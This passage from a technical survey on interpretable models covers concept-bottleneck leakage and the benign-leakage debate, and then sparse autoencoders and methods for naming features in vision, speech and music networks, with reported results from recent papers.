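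Koh and colleagues found little conflict between accurate concepts and accurate predictions. Parisini and colleagues showed that a model can have both and still leak. They trained two models on computer-generated pictures of 3D shapes, and each got every concept and every class right. When they replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model lost no accuracy, but the other fell 67 percentage points short of a classifier trained on true concepts because it had learned to depend on details of the scores that the true values lack. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

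They also found that leakage increases when training puts too little weight on the concepts, when the concepts don't cover everything the task requires, and when the final layer is too simple for the task. The last cause is a problem for editable explanations, because if the true rule involves a combination of concepts that a list of weights can't express, joint training tends to encode that combination in the concept scores. A more readable final layer can therefore make the concepts less trustworthy.

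A flawed bottleneck model can still have a low leakage score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured concept-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.002 for ECBM, whose score was low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The formula also compares only amounts of information. For example, if a "yellow belly" score actually detects garden feeders, but feeders and yellow bellies each provide 0.4 bits of information about the species, the score's leakage is zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise found that false concepts can show no leakage and that entirely accurate ones can leak.

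### Whether a bottleneck is faithful by construction

One view is that a bottleneck model does not need a faithfulness test, because its explanation describes the calculation that produced the prediction. The prediction is g(h(x)), and the explanation shows both the concept scores h(x) and the weights in g. A surrogate test, covered in a later section, would find no error.

Leakage researchers accept that the arithmetic is visible but reply that the concept names may be wrong, as with the "yellow belly" score that detects feeders. Both sides are right, because one is talking about faithfulness and the other about concept accuracy. The bottleneck guarantees only faithfulness, so builders still have to measure concept accuracy.

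The guarantee also holds only for models whose final layer uses the displayed scores and nothing else. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a list of numbers and predicts from those lists, but it shows the user only one score per concept. Saralajew and colleagues trained one that named the right species 76.9% of the time, while a linear classifier given only the displayed scores was right 69.7% of the time. Blurring the body part that a concept refers to changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average (on a 0 to 1 scale), so a user would see little in the scores to explain the change.

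### The case for keeping some leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that builders should control it instead, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, if nobody labelled "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. A model can recognise them accurately only if information about scales reaches its final layer by another route.

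Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation is split into a part C̄ᵢ that changes when a person corrects the concept and a leftover part Rᵢ, and R denotes all the leftover parts together.

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The leftovers contain everything in the image X that helps predict the label Y and that the true concepts C miss.
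- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept contributes to the prediction sits in the part that a person can correct, and other parts of the model don't duplicate it. (The subscript −i means "all concepts except i".)

To encourage this, training adds an *intervention loss*, which is the model's error when every concept is set to its true value. This trains the final layer to use correct concepts along with the leftovers.

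The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A leaky model, trained with this loss and given 500 extra unnamed activations, named 73.3% of the birds correctly. A non-leaky model, with independently trained parts and no extra activations, named 47.6% correctly. Their concept scores were about equally accurate, and correcting concepts by hand improved both models. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights, compared with 4.45 for two training runs of the non-leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model should not count as interpretable if the non-leaky one does.

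One answer is that five large weights are only part of the calculation. The 500 unnamed activations could outweigh them together, and the gain of 26 percentage points must come largely from information that the 22 concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the leaky model explains itself only in part, but considers a partial explanation of an accurate model better than the alternative. That is reasonable for someone correcting individual predictions. It is less satisfactory for someone editing the rules, who can't inspect or rewrite what the unnamed activations contribute. (A later section covers how leakage can also defeat the deletion of a concept.)

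The two conditions are also too weak to guarantee that correcting a concept helps. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves that a correction can make predictions worse by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly. The final layer may have learned to combine a wrong score with leftover information, so correcting only the score disrupts the combination. The proof doesn't show that this is common. In the paper's experiments, however, the intervention loss did not reliably prevent harm when people corrected only some of the concepts, as busy people would. Adding a penalty for each further correction that increased the error made this harm much smaller.

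*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage of information about the task, but no leakage between concepts. Saralajew and colleagues also accept some leakage, as long as builders find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts for it.

The disagreement leads to different advice. Parisini and colleagues would have builders first train several classifiers on the true concept values. If none is accurate enough, the concept list is incomplete, and builders should add concepts or accept that the task doesn't suit this approach. Espinosa Zarlenga would keep the incomplete list, let the model also use information the concepts don't capture, train with the intervention loss, and report how well corrections work as the list gets shorter.

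### Remedies

Independent training doesn't use the model's own scores to train the final layer, so the layer can't learn to use hidden details in them. But it lowers accuracy when concepts are missing, as in the 47.6% above, and it doesn't stop a "yellow belly" detector from responding to feeders.

Turning the scores into yes-or-no values removes the information hidden in their decimals. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models leak less than those with continuous scores but often lose accuracy and are harder to train. Rounding the scores after training may achieve little. In the bird audit, a classifier using an ordinary bottleneck's continuous scores named 69.0% of species correctly, and one using the rounded scores named 68.5%. The 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to encode which of 200 species the model has recognised.

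A side channel, like the second linear layer that Yuksekgonul and colleagues added, makes the concept scores less likely to carry the missing information, but it hides part of each decision. Moreau and colleagues describe a text model, CT-CBM, that has a side channel during training and drops it afterwards. Their own method adds a leakage penalty to the training loss, which a later section covers.

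CT-CBM also keeps only concepts that it can detect reliably. This leaves less room for hidden information and gives people fewer scores to check. But it conflicts with the need for a complete list, because each concept removed may take away something the task requires and make the remaining scores more likely to leak information. After dropping unreliable concepts, a builder should therefore train a classifier on the true values of the remaining ones to see whether they are still enough for the task.

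## Finding and naming concepts inside a trained vision model

A list of concepts written in advance can include things that no picture shows. For photographs of skin lesions, language models have proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report", as De Santis and colleagues found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. A list can also omit something the network relies on. The alternative is to look for patterns in the network's activations that recur across many images, then work out what each pattern represents and name it.

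### Clusters and factors

ACE, a method from 2019, cuts the pictures of one class into segments, such as patches of fur or grass. It passes each segment through the network and groups the segments into clusters by their activations. If most segments in a cluster show stripes, the cluster serves as a "striped" concept, and TCAV can test whether that concept affects the network's prediction of the class.

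ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023) use non-negative matrix factorisation instead. They put the activations in a table A, with a row for each image or patch and a column for each channel of the network, and look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, stored as a pattern of activations. Each entry of U gives the amount of one concept in one image. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can add up but not cancel out, so they tend to represent parts of objects, such as wheels or ears.

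These methods usually analyse one class at a time and number their concepts instead of naming them. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, point out that the same factor may highlight the body of a guitar in one picture and the fretboard in another. Writing rules for a whole classifier requires concepts that keep their meaning across pictures and classes.

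### How a sparse autoencoder works

The simplest approach is to treat each neuron as a concept, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction in activation space that involves many neurons.

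A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector z as a sum of a few learned features from a large set, called a dictionary. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use the common TopK version:

scores: f(z) = TopK(z W_enc + b_enc)

reconstruction: ẑ = f(z) W_dec + b_dec

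The encoder, W_enc and b_enc, computes a score for every feature. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, which is a row of W_dec, then sums the results and adds the constant b_dec to give ẑ. Training adjusts W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec to minimise the squared error ‖z − ẑ‖², and needs no labels.

Here is an invented example with three activations, four features and K = 2. The activations for one patch of a bird photograph are z = (3.1, 3.9, 2.0). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and the constants are zero, which keeps the arithmetic short.

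| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.26 | 0 |

The score for feature 1 is 3.1 × 0.6 + 3.9 × 0.8 = 4.98. The reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.00 × (0, 0, 1) ≈ (2.99, 3.98, 2.00), which has a squared error of about 0.02. If feature 1 represents "yellow feathers" and feature 2 represents "twig", the patch contains a lot of yellow feathers and some twig. We could not have learned this from the first neuron alone, because features 1, 3 and 4 all raise its activation.

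Without a limit on active features, an SAE with more features than activations could reproduce every vector perfectly using meaningless directions. When it can use only a few features for each vector, it reconstructs the vectors more accurately with directions that recur across many images, and people hope they can name these directions.

Older SAEs penalize the size of the scores instead of using TopK. Their loss is ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|, where a higher λ leads to fewer active features. De Santis and colleagues use this version.

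### Layer, dictionary size and sparsity

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose which layer to analyse, how many features to allow and how many can be active at once. The table shows some recent choices.

| Network and training images | Activations | Features | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Santis: ResNet18, birds | 512 | 512 | 8 on average |
| De Santis: ResNet50, skin lesions | 2,048 | 512 | 17 on average |
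| De Santis: ResNet50, ImageNet | 2,048 | 8,192 | 39 on average |
| Ferrando: image encoder of Gemma 3, ImageNet | – | 8,192 | 25 per patch |
| Kulkarni: CLIP, ImageNet | 1,024 | 65,536 | – |

Early layers of a vision network mostly represent edges and textures, and later ones represent objects. A small dictionary of features may merge concepts that a person would keep apart, while a large one may split a concept into narrow variants and takes more work to name. Letting more features be active at once makes the reconstruction more accurate but each feature harder to interpret.

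De Santis and colleagues found no single setting that worked for all their datasets, so they tracked several measures and inspected sample features. They also removed features that were rarely or never active. The bird classifier kept about 98% of its accuracy when it used reconstructed activations, so the features captured most of the information it needed to classify birds.

Retraining an SAE can also change its features, because training starts from random numbers and several dictionaries may reconstruct the activations about equally well. One run might produce a "yellow bird" feature, and the next might produce separate features for "yellow" and "bird". A rule about feature 4,127 would then refer to something else, or to nothing. Averaging results over several runs doesn't always account for this problem. De Santis and colleagues report small differences between three runs, but all three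 used the same concept labels, so the results don't show what would happen with a new set of features. A team that writes rules on SAE features should therefore save the SAE and treat it as part of the model.

### Naming a feature from the images that activate it

The standard way to name a feature is to collect the images that activate it most and ask a person or a multimodal language model what they have in common. *Concepts from Representations* adds a second step, in which a language model scores each concept and discards those that are hard to see, don't help to separate the classes, or describe the background. Discarding background concepts makes sense when building a new classifier that shouldn't use the background, but when explaining an existing classifier, it could remove evidence that the classifier relies on, for example, grass to recognise cows.

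*Discover-then-Name* names a feature without example images by comparing the feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for a large vocabulary and picking the closest word. This works only for CLIP's own features, because other networks' activations have no matching vectors for words.

Names based on top images can also describe the wrong part of the picture. For example, the top images for a feature that detects branches may all contain birds. For one such feature, the language model produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Ferrando and colleagues therefore tried switching the feature on without showing the model any real image.

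They used vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its activations to a language model. They gave the encoder a plain white image and added the feature's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at every position in one layer. They then asked the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image. For the branch feature, it answered, "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries."

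Ferrando and colleagues compared this method, which they call steering, with naming a feature from its top five images. For the image-based method, they either masked the parts of each image where the feature was inactive or marked the active parts with a heatmap. They also combined the two methods by showing the model the top images while the feature was switched on.

Each name was tested by generating images from it and checking whether these images activated the feature more than random photographs did. The table shows the AUROC for this comparison, where 0.5 is chance.

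| Source of the name | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, white image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Both, masked | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Both, heatmap | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

The combination was the best throughout, and steering alone was the worst. But this test can't detect the mistake that steering was meant to fix. If a branch feature is wrongly named "bird perched on a branch", a picture generated from that name will still contain a branch and activate the feature.

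A second test is better suited to finding such mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues used a segmentation model to mark the area of each picture that fitted the feature's name, then measured how well it overlapped with the area where the feature was active, with 1 being a perfect overlap. On the middle layer of Gemma 3, steering and masked top images each scored 0.211, and the combination scored 0.216. All the methods scored low, probably partly because of errors by the segmentation model.

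Ferrando and colleagues also looked at the 300 features for which steering and top images differed most on this second test. With heatmaps, names from top images described an animal for 125 features that steering had identified as background. With masks, which hide the animal, this happened for only 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. Because these features were the largest disagreements, they don't show how common the mistake is overall.

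Steering can also produce wrong names, because a language model may invent an answer. When Ferrando and colleagues showed Gemma 3 the white image without switching on any feature, the two smaller versions correctly described a blank space, but the largest described a bird in flight. But steering with random directions gave AUROCs of about 0.44, so the names for real features were not just inventions. Names from top images tended to score better when steering had produced a similar name, so agreement between the two methods is a useful check.

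Even after choosing the best of the three names for each feature, Ferrando and colleagues kept only about 5,000 of the 7,690 features that were ever active, because the names of the others did not meet minimum scores on the two tests. A team that wants to use these features as columns for rules will probably have to discard many of them.

### Naming the reason for one decision

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, describe a method called TEXTER that names what contributed to a particular prediction. It works in four steps:

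1. Find the six neurons or SAE features that contributed most to the predicted class.
2. Create an artificial picture that activates them as strongly as possible.
3. Convert the classifier's activations for that picture into CLIP's vector space, using a linear map trained on ordinary photographs.
4. Choose the closest phrases from a list of 130, most of them written by a language model for the predicted class.

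For a photograph of a cat among cushions, an earlier method that used the whole picture answered "cushions", while TEXTER answered "whisker spots".

Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the artificial pictures preserved what had driven the original predictions. With an ordinary vision transformer (ViT), the classifier gave the artificial picture the original label in 11% of cases using the encoder's raw output and 99% using SAE features. With ResNet-50, an older kind of network, the raw output did better, with 92% compared with 83% for SAE features. SAEs therefore seem more useful for some networks than for others.

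The evidence for the names is weaker. Since the phrases come from a list for the predicted class, even a poor choice will sound reasonable. On ResNet-50, the CLIP similarity between the chosen phrases and the artificial pictures was 0.227, compared with 0.205 for phrases picked at random from the list. Yamauchi and colleagues also compared the methods against TEXTER's own artificial pictures, which favours TEXTER over methods that describe the original photograph.

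### Fixing the names before the factorisation

Akash and colleagues return to matrix factorisation but choose the names first. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), asks a language model for 25 visual concepts per class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats. It then moves a red circle across each picture, as SALF-CBM does, and uses CLIP to score every concept at every position. These scores form a fixed table S, which replaces U in the factorisation:

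A ≈ S Wᵀ

LAD has to learn only W, the pattern of activations that goes with each named concept. For a new picture, it keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the network's activations. It doesn't need CLIP at this stage, and the classifier stays unchanged throughout.

In tests that add or remove concepts (covered in a later section), LAD did best on adding them, and FACE, a factorisation method with unnamed concepts, did best on removing them. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn S freely, accuracy stayed the same but the removal score fell sharply, so the CLIP scores affect which patterns the method finds.

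Using a fixed list of names does not guarantee that the names are right. If CLIP gives "pointy ears" and "whiskers" high scores at the same positions, LAD has little information to distinguish their activation patterns. If a cat classifier relies on sofas but the list contains only parts of cats, LAD has to attribute the sofa's activations to those parts or leave them unexplained.

### A bottleneck built from the network's own features

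These naming methods don't change how the classifier makes its decisions, so they give people nothing to edit. De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan used SAE features to build a new concept bottleneck model called M-CBM.

De Santis and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an existing classifier and asked GPT-4.1 to name each feature. GPT-4.1 saw ten images that activated the feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that didn't. Five of the inactive images closely resembled the activating ones, which encouraged more specific names. The researchers then merged near-duplicate concepts, leaving 278 for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

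M-CBM treats each name as only a hypothesis about its feature, so it does not use the SAE's scores in the bottleneck. Instead, GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept as showing it or not. M-CBM trains a new concept layer on these labels and a sparse linear layer on top. This makes the scores more likely to match their names, but M-CBM therefore explains its own decisions and not those of the original classifier.

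To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues limited how many concepts contribute to a decision. A concept's contribution is the size of its score multiplied by its weight, and they counted how many concepts it took to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three make up 9.5 out of 10, so the count is 3. The table shows accuracy when the average count is 5. Balanced accuracy gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight.

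| | Birds | Skin lesions | Skin lesions, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, labelling every concept on all images | 69.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-Free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, best version | 48.1% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 60.2% |

M-CBM was the most accurate bottleneck model on every dataset, but its accuracy was 3 percentage points below the original network's on birds and nearly 7 below on skin lesions. Allowing more concepts narrowed the gap on skin lesions to about 4 points. De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours".

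The concepts are less certain than the accuracy figures. On the bird photographs, GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels only 69% of the time, although those labels are noisy. Showing it one picture at a time instead of 25 raised agreement to 74%, but would have increased the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The real concepts gave better accuracy when only three to five contributed to a decision, but with ten or more, the random phrases were about as accurate. Leakage therefore remains a problem even when the concepts come from the network.

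The explanations can still expose a mistake. M-CBM misdiagnosed one lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. A dermatologist could plausibly review all 73 skin concepts and their weights.

### Adding concepts that an autoencoder missed

An SAE may also fail to find the concept that an expert wants to use. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, presented at CVPR 2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues compared the 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP with a list of 4,729 concepts for ImageNet classes. They found features for only 73% of the concepts. The true coverage may be higher because they gave each feature just one name, so a feature named "beak" would not count towards "bill".

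They also scored how well each feature matched its name and how well switching it on made a vision-language model name the concept. Only 19% of features were above average on both. The cut-offs were simply the averages, so this figure doesn't tell us how many features are good enough to use. More striking is how little the two scores have to do with each other. About 39% of features were above average for matching their names and 44% for changing the output, so we would expect 17% to be above average on both if the scores were unrelated. A clear name therefore says little about whether a feature can change the model's output. (A later section covers the reliability of steering.)

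Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy, CB-SAE, deletes the features with the lowest combined scores and keeps about 30,000. It then adds a feature for each concept on the user's list that the remaining features don't cover. It trains the new features using CLIP's scores as labels, so CLIP's mistakes can carry over, as in other label-free methods.

For the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, the average score for how well features match their names rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and the average score for how well they change the output rose from 0.198 to 0.261. Most of this improvement came from deleting weak features, since the remaining ones already averaged 0.238 and 0.263. The added features matched their names better (0.323) but were slightly less effective at changing the output (0.231). Their main benefit is that an expert can get a feature for a concept they request.

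### Training a sparse model from the start

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, made CLIP itself sparse, so it needs no separate autoencoder. They expanded its final layer from 768 numbers to 55,296, set negative values to zero, and trained the model on 2.2 billion captioned pictures with CLIP's usual objective. On average, about 365 features (0.66%) were active for an image. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this kind of training with non-negative values is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind ICE and CRAFT.

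The sparse model was about as accurate as an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. It averaged 75.6% on six image-classification tests, against 75.1% for the ordinary model, but was slightly worse on ImageNet itself (77.1% against 78.0%) and at finding the right picture for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Its larger final layer increases the number of parameters in the image encoder by 14%, which may account for some of the sparse model's accuracy.

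Sparse CLIP's features also seem somewhat clearer than those of SAEs. Qin and colleagues measured the similarity between images that activate the same feature. It averaged 0.549 for Sparse CLIP and about 0.52 for two published SAEs, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole.

Naming is simpler because the same features respond to words and pictures. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and named each feature after the words that activated it most. The words and pictures matched well for most features, but not always exactly. The pictures for a "British" feature showed currency, buildings and food, while its words were mostly names of cities.

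Some Sparse CLIP features changed their meaning completely during training. One responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham. Names and rules would therefore need checking after any further training. Sparse CLIP's main limitation is that it is a new model, so it can't explain a classifier that a hospital or company already uses.

### Are the neurons readable already?

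All this work on learned features assumes that neurons are too mixed up to use directly, and several researchers now dispute that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence from Inception v1. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata blames the network's architecture and weak tools instead of superposition. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

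Cammarata studied both vision and language models, but the more detailed follow-up studies are about language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

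A single neuron can still respond to more than one kind of input. One neuron in the study added the name "John" both when the text was about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it was about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its effect is easy to describe, but treating it as a detector for either subject would often be wrong. In an editing layer, a score has to show that a concept is present, so what activates a neuron matters as much as what the neuron contributes.

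The number of neurons is another obstacle, because an explanation that involves thousands of them is unreadable even if each neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers 23 open language models and reports that, for each token (a word or part of one), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

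The raw activations of vision transformers worked badly in TEXTER, but this does not necessarily contradict Cammarata. TEXTER used the encoder's final output, while the language-model studies looked at hidden units inside the network's layers. A fair test for vision would compare such hidden units with SAE features on the same transformer, using the same naming method and images.

If neurons did as well in such a test, they would be the better choice for editable explanations. They are part of the network, so using them adds no reconstruction error, and they stay the same unless someone retrains the network. They would still need names, and people would still have to check those names.

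## Finding concepts inside speech and music models

The methods for finding features in vision models, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), also run on speech and music models. Working out what each feature responds to is harder when the examples are sounds.

### Why sound is harder than pictures

Audio models often work on slices of about 20 milliseconds. A listener cannot recognise a sound from such a short slice, whereas a small patch of a photograph often shows something identifiable, such as an ear or a wheel. Many audio concepts exist only as a pattern over many slices. A laugh, for example, is a string of short bursts.

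Sounds also overlap. Laughter and applause add together into a single wave, so a stretch of a recording may belong to both, whereas a cow in a photograph hides the grass behind it.

Labeling audio features by hand is slow because people have to hear clips one at a time, whereas they can take in ten thumbnails at a glance. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, estimated how long it would take to label one SAE trained on the music generator MusicGen. Even if only 1% of its 65,536 features needed labels, playing ten 10-second examples of each would take 18.2 hours, not counting time to think about them.

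Language models that accept audio can write the descriptions instead, but they misidentify some sounds. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, used six such models to describe short extracts. Captions from three of the models led to "explosion" as a concept for applause, and captions from four led to "sneezing" as a concept for dogs.

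### Playlists as examples of concepts

In an early attempt to overcome the shortage of labels, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022) used playlists that people had already made. In *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, they treated each of 3,635 playlists from the streaming service Deezer as examples of one concept, such as a genre, mood or instrument. For each playlist, they trained a concept vector on the activations of an existing music network, as in TCAV. The vectors distinguished songs in a playlist from other songs with an average accuracy of 83.8%.

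The method failed on playlists, such as film soundtracks, whose songs were linked by something other than their sound. The network also couldn't distinguish Japanese jazz from British jazz. Afchar and colleagues dropped the 192 playlists for which accuracy was below 70%.

Many of the remaining vectors pointed in similar directions because genres and moods blend into one another. A single song could therefore activate too many concepts for a person to write rules about. Afchar and colleagues arranged the concepts in a tree, with broad ones like "pop" near the top and niche ones below. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) raises the related objection that newer work on music SAEs studies features one by one and overlooks the relations between them.

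### Autoencoders for Whisper and HuBERT

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of SAEs for speech. It covers every encoder layer of two models, Whisper and HuBERT, with a separate SAE for each layer, trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser, and HuBERT learns from untranscribed speech by predicting hidden parts of a recording. Each SAE converts 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active in each slice of audio.

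To test whether the features were stable, they trained a second set of SAEs for HuBERT from different random starting values. They counted a feature as stable if the second SAE had a feature that overlapped with it enough that the slices where both were active made up more than half of the slices where either was. The table gives the percentage of stable features, calculated from the paper's counts.

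| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Sound effects | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

The paper's headline claim that over half the features are stable therefore holds only for some later layers and some kinds of recording. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because a feature that never activates on the test recordings can't match anything. The paper doesn't report this stability comparison for Whisper. At most 3% of HuBERT's features had a match in Whisper, so a team that switched models would have to name its features again.

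Some individual features matched a label. One HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6, and others responded to laughter, sighs, sneezes, or the start or end of speech. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

Aparin and colleagues also tried naming features automatically. They joined the slices that activated a feature into two-second clips, captioned the clips and had a language model summarise the captions. This produced plausible names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but a feature for the syllable "ba" was named "a man is speaking". The captioning model had been trained mainly on music and environmental sounds, and the joined slices lacked the context that normally helps identify a sound.

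### A thousand features for one vowel

Ideally, an editor could control each concept with one feature. Aparin and colleagues tested how close HuBERT's features come to this, using recordings of five people pronouncing letters of the alphabet. They removed features one after another, starting with those that best distinguished "A" from the other vowels, and retrained a classifier after each removal to see which vowels it could still recognise.

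Removing 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, almost erased "A", while the other vowels remained recognisable until about 27% had been removed. This gap suggests that the features for "A" are partly separate from the rest. The abstract describes the result as "requiring removal of only 19-27% of features to erase a concept" and concludes that the SAE separates concepts effectively, but 27% is the point where the other vowels start to become harder to recognise, not an upper limit for erasing "A". The body of the paper is more cautious, noting that removing only tens of features can erase a concept in SAEs for text.

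An editor who has to change 1,152 features is far from having one control per concept, and erasing a speaker's accent took even more, about 2,000. If each of five vowels needed 1,152 features of its own, together they would use 5,760 of the 6,144, leaving fewer than 400 for every other property of speech.

One or two of the best features were enough to identify a vowel accurately. A rule for detecting "A" therefore needs only one or two columns, and an editing layer restricted to a few such columns could work well. Making the original network ignore "A" is far harder because many other features also contain some information about it.

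The count also depends on the classifier. One with a standard penalty on large weights could no longer recognise a vowel after only 160 to 400 features (3–6%) were removed. Aparin and colleagues trust the higher count from the unpenalised classifier more, because that classifier can use any remaining information. However, they had fewer training recordings than features, which made the unpenalised classifier numerically unstable, so neither count is exact.

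### Stopping Whisper from hearing speech in noise

Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these mistakes from the SAE's features, then took the 100 features with the largest weights. While Whisper ran, they shifted each of these features in the direction that made a mistake less likely. The first three rows of the table show how often Whisper detected speech in three collections of non-speech recordings. The last row shows the word error rate on real speech, which counts wrong, missing and extra words.

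| | Before steering | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musan | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| FSD50K | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| WHAM | 51% | 14% | 3% |
| Word error rate | 5.1% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

At strength 1, false detections fell by about 70% on average, and Whisper made roughly one extra error per 250 words. At strength 3, false detections almost disappeared, but Whisper also lost almost all of its ability to transcribe speech. A simpler method, which adds one fixed direction to the activations without using an SAE, reduced the three rates to 20%, 15% and 32% with a word error rate of 5.3%.

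Some of the improvement came from inserting the SAE, which lowered the false detection rate on WHAM from 51% to 36% without any steering, according to the appendix. The study also measured false detections mainly through Whisper's own estimate that a recording contains no speech, which is not quite the same as counting invented words in its transcripts. Still, the features were selected on FSD50K and worked on the other two collections, so they weren't specific to one set of noises.

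### Choosing clips that represent a feature

Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, studied Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes audio as well as text. Their method, whose name stands for "Audio Retrieve and Describe", has three stages:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of one layer.
2. For each feature, retrieve the four clips that represent it best and the four that represent it least.
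3. Keep the 5,000 features whose best clips are most alike, caption those clips, and have a second language model describe what the captions share.

The main new idea is that the second stage ranks clips by the feature's mean activation multiplied by its coverage, the share of the clip's slices in which it is active. If a feature reaches 10 in one slice out of ten and is zero in the rest, its mean is 1 and its coverage is 0.1, so the clip scores 0.1. A clip where the feature stays at 0.9 throughout has a slightly lower mean but full coverage, so it scores 0.9. The ranking favours sounds that last, such as rain. This could be a disadvantage for a door slam or a cough, which fills only a small part of most clips.

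In the third stage, CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, measures how similar the clips are. Faisal and colleagues also used it to compare the resulting names with the labels of a sound-effects collection. AR&D scored an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.45 when they ranked clips by coverage alone, 0.42 with mean activation alone and 0.08 with the model's raw neurons instead of SAE features. Using CLAP both to select features and to grade their names probably inflates AR&D's score.

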